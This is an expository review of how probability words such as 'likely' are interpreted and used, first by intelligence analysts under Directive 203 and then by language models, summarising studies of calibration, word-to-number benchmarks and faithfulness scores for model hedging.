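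Friedman and colleagues note that a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. It gave confidence levels instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, whereas the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely, or thought it was just as likely but had thinner evidence.

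Everyday hedges have the same ambiguity. "I'm not sure" can mean that the odds are poor or that the speaker has little evidence.

### Whether readers follow the official meanings

Wintle and colleagues' experiment mainly tested whether readers use the directive's definitions when they read sentences from intelligence reports. The participants were members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. Each person read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had meant. One group saw the official range in brackets after each term. A second group could click on a link to the full table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a fourth had no guide.

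The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, for example, that range and the official band of 5 to 20 per cent share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent. The average overlap was 66 per cent with the numbers in brackets and 32 per cent with no guide. It was 39 per cent with the link and 40 per cent with the mouse-over text, little better than with no guide. Readers' best guesses were closer to the standard than their ranges were, falling inside the official band 82 per cent of the time with brackets and 59 per cent without a guide.

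The link failed mostly because people didn't use it. Only 47 per cent of those who had it ever opened the table, and they typically opened it for two of the eight sentences. Readers of real intelligence reports may often miss the scale too, because it is usually printed in a separate table. Printing the range in brackets did not produce full agreement either. Anyone who copied that range would have scored 100 per cent, so many people must have adjusted it, perhaps because of what they already thought about the word or the event.

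Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on sentences from the climate panel's reports, which produced much less agreement. Readers' best guesses fell within the panel's ranges 21 per cent of the time with no guide, 19 per cent with a table and 30 per cent with brackets. Agreement may have been low partly because the panel's ranges are open-ended, so readers can't easily tell whether "likely" stops at 90 per cent, where "very likely" begins, or goes up to 100.

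An organisation could build a scale from the meanings readers already give the terms, instead of asking them to learn a new one. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10, fitted each of eight terms. They averaged the answers and assigned each part of the range to the term that fitted it best. They then checked the new scale against the judgments of 27 British analysts. On average, 79 per cent of these judgments fell inside the new bands, compared with 53 per cent for the US scale and 56 per cent for the British one. For most terms, the British analysts' readings were closer to the US definitions than to those of British Defence Intelligence.

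The method also worked for climate terms. A scale built from Americans' answers captured 50 per cent of British readers' interpretations and 45 per cent of Australian readers'. The panel's own scale captured 27 and 25 per cent, even though these readers had access to it.

The groups of analysts were small, and much of the improvement came at the ends of the scale. The US band for "almost certainly" is only four points wide. The Canadian analysts hardly distinguished the term from "very likely". On average, they thought "almost certainly" best fitted 84 per cent and "very likely" 83 per cent. A scale that matched this usage would have to treat the two terms as synonyms. That would remove a source of misunderstanding, but analysts could no longer use the scale to tell a policymaker that the chance of an attack was 98 per cent rather than 85.

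### What is lost by rounding to words

Friedman and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with 888,328 forecasts from a US government-sponsored tournament held between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. The researchers scored the forecasts, rounded each to the midpoint of its band on a given scale, and scored them again.

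They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 99 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 97 per cent, the midpoint of "almost certain", raises the score to 0.0009. The score rises to 0.028 with "high confidence", which the researchers treated as the top third of the scale, and to 0.0625 with "we assess", which they treated as the top half.

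Rounding to vaguer terms could also, in principle, improve the scores of overconfident people, because if the event does not happen, the forecast of 97 per cent scores slightly better than the forecast of 99. In the tournament, however, rounding made forecasts less accurate overall.

| Scale | Number of bands | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase, best forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
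| Directive 203's likelihood terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Confidence levels | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| "We assess" and similar verbs | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

(The best forecasters are the 2 per cent with the best scores each year.)

The percentages for the best forecasters are very large partly because their original errors were close to zero. The medians are lower, at 1.7 per cent for the directive's terms and 141.7 per cent for the two-band scale. Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numbers to their words. The results support this most strongly for the best forecasters. For participants as a whole, the directive's seven terms reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, and most of the lost accuracy came from wording vaguer than the directive allows.

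But these figures overstate how well words work in practice, because rounding to the midpoint assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean exactly 67.5 per cent, and surveys show that readers differ widely. The participants were also volunteers, not intelligence analysts, and made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. They gave numbers from the start, so the study shows what rounding removes from a numerical estimate, but not whether people think differently when they have to answer in words.

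### How accurate analysts' estimates have been

An agency has to keep count of outcomes to find out whether the events it calls "likely" happen as often as the scale implies. Most agencies don't, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). One exception was a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts put a number beside each forecast in internal drafts, as in "very unlikely [1/10]", and left the numbers out of the finished reports. Wintle and colleagues recount that the analysts resisted this at first, because percentages in particular might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but later got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments.

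*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Discrimination was also high, with an AUROC of 0.94, and senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones.

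The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events happened more often than their high probabilities implied, and less often than their low ones did. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 13 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes reduced it to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 7.5 out of 10 to 9, and 9 out of 10 to 10. They worked out this correction from the same forecasts they applied it to, and they warn other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

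The results are good partly because forecasts that were too vague to score were left out. About 16 per cent of the unit's unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words, such as "could" or "might", that the analysts considered too vague to translate into one. A fifth of the numbered forecasts described the event too loosely for the experts to judge clearly whether it had happened. When Mandel and Barnes gave the unnumbered forecasts a probability of 50 per cent, the average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good. When they instead gave partial scores to the unclear outcomes, it worsened to 0.090.

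It is less certain that the analysts were better than other experts. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the best political forecasters explained about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while the Canadian forecasts explained 76 per cent. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that the two results might not be comparable, because the analysts would look more skilled than they were if, for instance, they had easier questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 verbal forecasts, which the researchers translated into numbers. It again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence, and it found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' success.

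### What the analyst believed

The underconfidence has two possible explanations, and a track record isn't enough to tell them apart. The analysts may have sincerely thought an event had a 75 per cent chance when their evidence justified 90, which would be a failure of factual calibration. Or they may have privately thought 90 and written 75, because a confident mistake would hurt them more than a cautious success would help, which would be a failure of faithfulness.

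Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were underconfident partly because of a professional norm of caution, since they have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The underconfidence was greater on topics that mattered more to policymakers, which could mean that analysts were protecting themselves or that they sincerely doubted themselves more when the stakes were high.

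Kent wrote that analysts facing a difficult estimate look for an expression that seems to have a definite meaning but frees them from responsibility for it. "Serious possibility" was one of these. Another was "it appears", which leaves unclear who is making the judgment. Readers can also press analysts for an estimate when they have none. Kent complained that an analyst who said something was impossible to estimate would hear "what are you paid for, anyway?" An analyst in that position may write "probably" just to have an answer. Under the directive, the reader would then take the word to mean 55 to 80 per cent, although the analyst never had a probability in mind.

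The directive does address honesty by forbidding analysts to shape their judgments to suit a policy, and analysts can take complaints about political pressure to the ombuds. Such rules are harder to enforce than a list of terms, because a reviewer can see whether a report uses "likely" and gives reasons for it, but not whether its author would have said "very likely" in private.

Analysts do face political pressure over their judgments. In 2025 a US intelligence memo found it unlikely that Venezuela's government was coordinating with violent criminals in the United States, which undercut the administration's case for using the Alien Enemies Act. Just Security reports that the chief of staff to the director of national intelligence told officials to revise the memo so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. The new version had softer wording but kept the original judgment.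 Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts have since learned from firings and the loss of security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

Even without such pressure, the probability in a finished report may not be any one person's belief. Mandel and Barnes describe how an analyst drafts each forecast, a manager reviews it, and colleagues and other officials often comment. If the analyst thinks an event has a 90 per cent chance and the manager thinks 60, they may settle on "likely", which under the directive covers the manager's estimate but not the analyst's.

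## Tests of how language models read and choose probability words

A language model's "probably", like an analyst's, may not correspond to any definite probability. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a percentage and asking for a suitable word, or by giving it a word and asking for the percentage. Both tests measure how the model uses probability words rather than its own uncertainty, because the model doesn't have to answer a question that it might get wrong.

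### From a word to a number

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". Each model had to rate each expression ten times, using a whole number from 0 to 100. The researchers stated in the prompt that a higher number always meant more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in trial runs. They compared the models' averages with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people.

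The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher values than people did. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

For the other words, the gap was small. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, because people place "unlikely" further from an even chance than "likely". The models' averages add up to about 96, so the two words are closer to equally far from an even chance. On average, models read each word about 5 points higher than people do. The same calculation gives a gap of about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The gap may be slightly larger for negative words, but the evidence for that is weak.

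If a model gives "unlikely" the same meaning when it writes as when it reads, a patient who reads that side effects are unlikely will infer a lower risk than the model associates with the word. But a 5-point error matters little when individual readers can differ by 30 points on what "likely" means.

The result for "possible" is weaker than it looks. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) found the opposite difference, with four chatbots averaging 30 per cent and people averaging 43. The chatbots ranged from 14 per cent for Grok 2.0 to 56 for Gemini 2.0, so their average depends heavily on the choice of chatbots. The human averages also mix different senses of the word.

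When models were asked to explain their numbers, most became more consistent from run to run, but the differences between models grew. Several of the GPT-5 models became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because they used one of its meanings in some runs and another in others. A few explanations revealed plain misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, put "impossible" at 90 per cent at least once. GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1 per cent because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

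Readers sometimes need a chatbot to interpret a probability word differently from the public. In European Commission guidance, a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1 and 10 per cent of patients. People read the word as 59 per cent on average, and the averages for the four chatbots Jackson and colleagues tested ranged from 17 to 66 per cent. A patient who asks a chatbot what "common" means on a medicine leaflet may have a misreading confirmed. When the researchers phrased questions as a patient might, ChatGPT-4o gave no figure 94 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none 31 per cent of the time.

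### The round trip

A model could interpret probability words well and still choose them badly, so *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also tests the two skills together. The researchers draw a random number between 0 and 100 and ask the model for a word or short phrase that describes that probability. In a separate query, they ask the model what probability the phrase represents. The error is the distance between the original number and the model's answer.

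Suppose a model uses only five phrases, which it reads as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Researchers ask it to put 43 per cent into words, and it replies "about even". In the next query it reads "about even" as 50 per cent, so the error is 7 points. No other phrase would have given a smaller error, because 50 is the closest of the five values to 43. If the model had chosen "unlikely" and then read it as 30 per cent, the error would have been 13 points, 6 of them due to a poor choice of phrase.

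A model that uses only a few values can't avoid some error. Each of the five values covers a band 20 points wide, and a random point in a band is on average a quarter of the width, or 5 points, from the middle. With k distinct values the bands are 100/k wide, so the lowest possible average error is 25/k. A model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so an average error of 25 or more is no better than a constant answer.

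Each model made 150 round trips. The table shows ten of the 19.

| Model | Distinct values (k) | Lowest possible error (25/k) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
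| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

(Errors are in percentage points. "8B" means 8 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

The best models do very well. If an analyst applied Directive 203's seven likelihood terms perfectly and a reader took each term as the midpoint of its band, the reader's average error would be about 4.6 points, assuming the end bands stretch to 0 and 100. GPT-5.5's average error is roughly the same. Real analysts and readers would do worse because they disagree about what the words mean.

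The bottom three models in the table and Qwen 14B did worse than a constant answer. To see whether their words carried any information, the researchers randomly re-paired each model's starting and final numbers 5,000 times. For Mistral 7B, about one random pairing in ten did at least as well as the real one, so its round trips may have been no better than chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline. For Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano, the real pairing almost always beat the random ones, so their words carried some information despite the large errors.

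Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 4 8B also chose words inconsistently, giving about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always gave the same phrase.

A low error shows only that a model's conversions from numbers to words and from words to numbers agree with each other. A model that used "unlikely" for an 80 per cent chance and interpreted "unlikely" as 80 per cent would have zero error but would mislead readers. The result for GPT-5.5 is reassuring because the separate word-to-number test rules out this kind of idiosyncratic usage.

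### From a known distribution to a phrase

Chatbots increasingly have to explain the output of other statistical models. A flood model, for instance, may produce a hundred estimates of the probability of a flood, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The centre of these estimates indicates how likely a flood is, and their spread indicates how uncertain that probability is. This resembles Directive 203's distinction between likelihood and analytic confidence.

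Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine models could put both properties into words. They drew the estimates from 100 Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1. Each curve peaked at one of ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, and a hypothetical sample size from 50 to 950 set its width, with larger samples giving narrower curves.

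For each distribution, a model saw 100 estimates and chose one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also chose one of seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers varied the subject (floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants and northern lights) and the models' temperature setting, and ran every case ten times.

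The main score, called calibration, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values, not whether predictions come true. It compares pairs of distributions to which a model gave different phrases. A pair scores 1 if the stronger phrase went to the distribution with the higher value, 0.5 if the values were equal, and 0 otherwise. The average is multiplied by a penalty for unused phrases, log(phrases used) ÷ log(7). A separate consistency score measures how often a model repeated its choice when given the same input again.

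| Model | Order score, likelihood | Order score, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
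| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 chose likelihood phrases almost perfectly, using one phrase for each peak value and moving up the list as the peak rose. Its average error against published expert ranges was 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for most of the other models. Consistency alone is not enough, since DeepSeek R1 7B nearly always gave the same likelihood phrase for the same input, but its phrases hardly followed the numbers.

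Every model did badly on uncertainty, scoring 0.40 or lower. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however wide the distribution was. The scoring makes this look worse than it is, because a model that used only two of the seven phrases would score just 0.36 even if it ordered them perfectly. Avoiding the extreme phrases was also partly sensible, because even the widest distributions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and few people would call an estimate that precise "completely uncertain".

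The hypothetical sample size is also an imperfect measure of the uncertainty visible to a model. At a sample size of 50, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 7 points when the peak is at 0.5 but only 3.5 when it is at 0.05. A model that based its answers on the visible scatter would rate the second case as more certain and get a lower main score for it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same choices against the variance instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Both models still scored far lower than they did on likelihood.

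To check whether the models were failing because they couldn't work out the statistics from a list of 100 numbers, the researchers put the exact peak and sample size in the prompt. This improved neither score for any model, and several of the smaller models did slightly worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in putting numbers into words. The argument is convincing for likelihood, because a model that has been told the peak is 0.85 has nothing left to calculate. It is weaker for uncertainty, because a sample size of 450 doesn't correspond to any everyday phrase unless you know that the other cases run from 50 to 950, and each prompt contained only one case.

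An earlier study by Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found similar limits in GPT-4. The researchers showed the model small sets of measurements and asked how likely the next one was to fall in a given range. In one example, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and the model had to choose between "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe" and two negative phrases to describe the chance that the next would be too. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four consistency measures. Its score on one was nearly perfect, but only because it often kept the same phrase as the probability rose, and that measure did not count this as an error. Telling the model to reason step by step clearly improved its score on only one of the four.

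### Earlier models and other languages

Tang and colleagues also gave models the 17 phrases from the University of Illinois survey in short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". GPT-4's median answers matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but differed by 10 points for "probable" and 15 for "likely". GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases, and the older GPT-3.5's answers did for 11.

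Sentences about "he" or "she" produced somewhat different numbers from the neutral ones, mainly for negative phrases in GPT-3.5, where the medians differed by 4 or 5 points. Gender may not be the reason, because changing "he" to "she" made almost no difference, and the gendered sentences were about habits, such as taking the bus to work, while most of the neutral ones were about events and places.

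The language of the prompt mattered more for some phrases. Estimates for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts in both GPT models, and those for "we doubt" differed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Translation may explain the larger shifts, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, differed from the survey on 12 phrases. But the people in that survey answered in English, so only a survey of Chinese speakers could show whether ERNIE-4 misread the Chinese phrases.

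Models also choose stronger or weaker wording depending on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) sorted the markers in GPT-4o's answers by strength. In Japanese, 59 per cent of the markers weakened the claim. Markers that strengthened the claim made up 42 per cent in English, 53 per cent in German and 80 per cent in Mandarin. This broadly matches what linguists have found about speakers of these languages, so readers may allow for it. But a bilingual reader comparing GPT-4o's answers in Japanese and Mandarin could easily take a difference in linguistic convention as a sign that the model is more confident in Mandarin.

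### When a model's own view leaks into its reading

A model has to set aside its own estimate of a claim's probability to read someone else's hedge correctly. Tang and colleagues' prompts did not require this, because they asked for the model's own probability of the event after it read the sentence. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked about the speaker's belief instead. Participants read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and had to say how likely Sonia thought rain was.

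The researchers asked 94 people and ten models what number each of 14 probability expressions conveyed. They began with claims that nobody could check, such as how many pets someone's boss has. Each answer's score was the percentage of people who gave the same number. The average person scored 17.6, GPT-4 scored 24.4, and seven of the ten models beat the average person. Because the most common answer scores highest and the models' answers varied less than people's, these results don't mean that the models understood the words better than people do.

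The researchers then repeated the test with 60 general-knowledge claims, each plainly true or plainly false. For example, a speaker might believe it is "probable" that the capital of Peru is Lima, or that it is some other city. The speaker uses the same word in both cases, so the answer should be the same. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap was as much as 49.5 points. People's answers shifted far less. On a further set of 400 science claims, every model but one showed gaps of 6 to 17 points.

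Some adjustment is reasonable. People are right about the capital of Peru more often than wrong, so someone who calls the right answer "possible" may well be surer than someone who says the same of a wrong one. A vague word leaves the most room for this inference, which would explain why "possible" had such a large gap. But the human participants mostly didn't make this inference, although they could have.

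Whether a claim is true can affect how a model summarizes scientists' confidence in it. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines on two invented studies whose authors thought their finding "probable". For a study that blamed climate change on human activity, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For one that linked vaccines to autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". Neither headline shows how sure the scientists were, though many readers would welcome the weaker one because the vaccine claim is false.

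Models similarly misread "I believe". *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether models could confirm that a person held a belief the person had just stated. Accuracy was as low as 54.4 per cent for false beliefs stated in the first person, compared with 80.7 per cent for beliefs in the third person. The models tended to correct the claim even though the question was only whether the speaker believed it.

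It is unclear how much of this persists in newer models, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested words without a claim attached. Context still affected the chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested in March 2025. For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and medical term, the number the chatbot gave changed significantly when the illness was more serious or the patient sounded anxious. Seriousness may also affect how people read such words, but a patient's anxiety doesn't change how common a side effect is.

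### Knowing the words and using them

Errors in reading and writing probability words can run in opposite directions. A model that reads "likely" as a higher probability than people do should, if it chose words in the same way, use weaker words than people do for a given number. Yet all nine models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested tended to choose phrases that were too strong, although the tendency was tiny in GPT-5.4. The two studies show that researchers can't infer how a model writes from how it reads, but they don't prove that any one model has both faults, because they used different models and benchmarks.

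GPT-4o allows a more direct comparison because it has been tested on both reading and using probability words. In Belem and colleagues' test, its average readings were within 6 points of people's. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* examined the hedges that GPT-4o attached to its own answers to science questions, and calculated which probability for each phrase best predicted whether the answer was right. That probability was 68 per cent for "almost certain", which people read as 92, and 36 per cent for "very likely", which people read as 85.

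The exact figures are doubtful. The value for "likely" was 0 per cent, and two other phrases had exactly the same value as "very likely", which suggests that the calculation used few examples of each phrase. The method also compares hedges with the accuracy of the answers, not with the model's internal confidence, so GPT-4o's "very likely" may have been faithful even where its answers were wrong.

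Hedges can be faithful only if the model and its readers mean the same thing by probability words. A model that used "probably" to mean 30 per cent would mislead readers even if it chose the word carefully. But a model could pass every one of these tests and still hedge unfaithfully, for example by writing "almost certainly Alex van Warmerdam" when it gives that name in only six of twenty attempts.

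## Comparing a model's hedges with how consistently it answers

To check whether a model's wording matches its confidence, researchers have to measure both on the same question. Most estimate confidence by asking the question many times and counting how often the model contradicts itself. This can reveal, for example, that a model wrote "almost certainly" about an answer it gives only six times in twenty. In 2024, Yona and colleagues combined the count of contradictions with a rating of the wording to produce a faithfulness score, which later studies have used or adapted.

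### From twenty answers to a score

The procedure for one question has five steps:

1. The model answers the question. At this step the software always picks the most likely token.
2. A second model, the judge, extracts the claim from the answer and rates its decisiveness from 0 to 1, going only by the wording.
3. The first model answers the same question 20 more times, now with random sampling.
4. The judge compares each new answer with the original claim and marks the contradictions.
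5. The researcher takes one minus the share of contradictions as the model's confidence, and one minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence as the faithfulness score.

A reply may make several claims. If there are n of them, each with a decisiveness d and a confidence c, the formula averages the gaps:

faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + |d₂ − c₂| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) ÷ n

Suppose a model answers that Alex van Warmerdam wrote *The Dress*, and 8 of the 20 new answers name someone else. Its confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If the original answer had no hedge, its decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the answer included "probably", which people read as about 0.7, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9. Too much hedging lowers the score as much as too little, so wording that conveyed only 0.2 would also score 0.6.

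Easy claims in a longer reply can hide one that needed a hedge, because the score averages the gap between how firmly the model states each claim and how confident it is in that claim. If a model states two facts without hedging, never contradicts the first, and has a confidence of 0.6 in the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the reply scores 0.8.

Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate of a model's confidence. If a model would contradict itself 40 per cent of the time in the long run, a sample of 20 will typically give a confidence between 0.49 and 0.71. Because of this sampling error, even perfectly worded answers of middling confidence would score about 0.09 below the maximum of 1 on average.

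### Semantic entropy

The contradiction count treats all rival answers alike. If 12 of 20 answers name van Warmerdam, the confidence is 0.6 whether the other eight all name Harold Pinter or each name a different person. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect made-up answers, distinguishes these cases. The researcher groups answers with the same meaning, finds each group's share p of the total, and adds up −p × ln(p) over the groups. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they differ more in meaning. Here it is 0.67 if the eight rivals all name Pinter and 1.50 if they name eight different people.

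Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about a question, not its confidence in one particular answer, so researchers can't directly subtract it from a decisiveness score. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, get a confidence figure from the same groups by taking the share of the largest one, which is 0.6 in both cases. (They use "faithfulness" in another sense, for how little the truth would surprise someone who had believed the wording.)

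### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness over many questions favors confident models. An unhedged answer's faithfulness equals the model's confidence in it, so a model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8. A less confident model that also never hedges would score lower, even though neither model expresses any uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the ten results. They call the final score conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. If a model never hedges, its group averages are about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which average to 0.5 however confident the model usually is.

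A model that words every answer firmly scores 0.5 on cMFG, but a model that attaches the same hedge to every answer does not. Papers that use cMFG nevertheless treat 0.5 as the score of any model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. The table shows what a model would score by using the same wording on every answer, if its answers filled all ten groups.

| Wording on every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
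|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| "Probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| "About even" | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model could therefore reach 0.71 by writing "probably" every time, which wouldn't help readers work out which answers to doubt. Wording picked at random from the whole range of decisiveness would score about 0.67. A score above 0.5 shows that a model doesn't word every answer firmly, but a score between 0.5 and about 0.75 doesn't show that it hedges the right answers. To show that, researchers also need the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

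### Scores from 2024 and 2025

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. PopQA's questions are about films, books and people, many of them obscure, while Natural Questions consists of questions from real users. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models produced no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. On PopQA, even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 in confidence, so the models had considerable uncertainty to express.

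Telling the models to hedge if they were uncertain helped some of them. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but it fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included four worked examples. GPT-4's score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 with worked examples based on its own answers. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models hedged some answers they would have repeated and didn't hedge some they would have contradicted. A model that added "probably" to every answer could therefore score at least 0.70.

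The score also leaves out replies that decline to answer, which made up about 1 per cent of replies to the plain prompt and 10 per cent when the prompt told the model to hedge. If a model's answers would have varied and it says it doesn't know, it is being faithful in an ordinary sense, but the score doesn't count this.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 16 models and 10 datasets covering mathematics, science exams and reading comprehension as well as factual questions. They tested each model without instructions and with four short, differently worded prompts that asked for hedging. The table gives the average cMFG over the ten datasets. The last column uses the best prompt for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, so it somewhat overstates the models' performance.

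| Model | No instruction | Best short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.62 |
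| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 8B, first stage | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, second stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Size made little difference. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 0.03 more than the 1.5-billion one with the best prompts, and the larger Tulu model did worse than the smaller. The wording of the request to hedge hardly mattered either. (The paper's own, longer prompts raised the scores further.)

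Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, had more effect. With the best prompts, the "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.03 and 0.07 higher than their base versions. Tulu 3 8B starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but scored 0.05 lower, so the kind of post-training matters too. Tulu's scores rose from 0.52 to 0.55 over three stages of learning, first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check.

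Liu and colleagues also compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlation was distinguishable from zero for only two of the 16 models, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (0.65) and the first stage of Tulu 3 8B (0.40). Tulu's correlation fell to −0.08 after preference training, although its cMFG rose slightly. The base Llama result suggests that post-training may sometimes weaken an existing link between decisiveness and confidence. But the base version of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of only 0.14, and these figures compare averages over batches of answers rather than individual answers.

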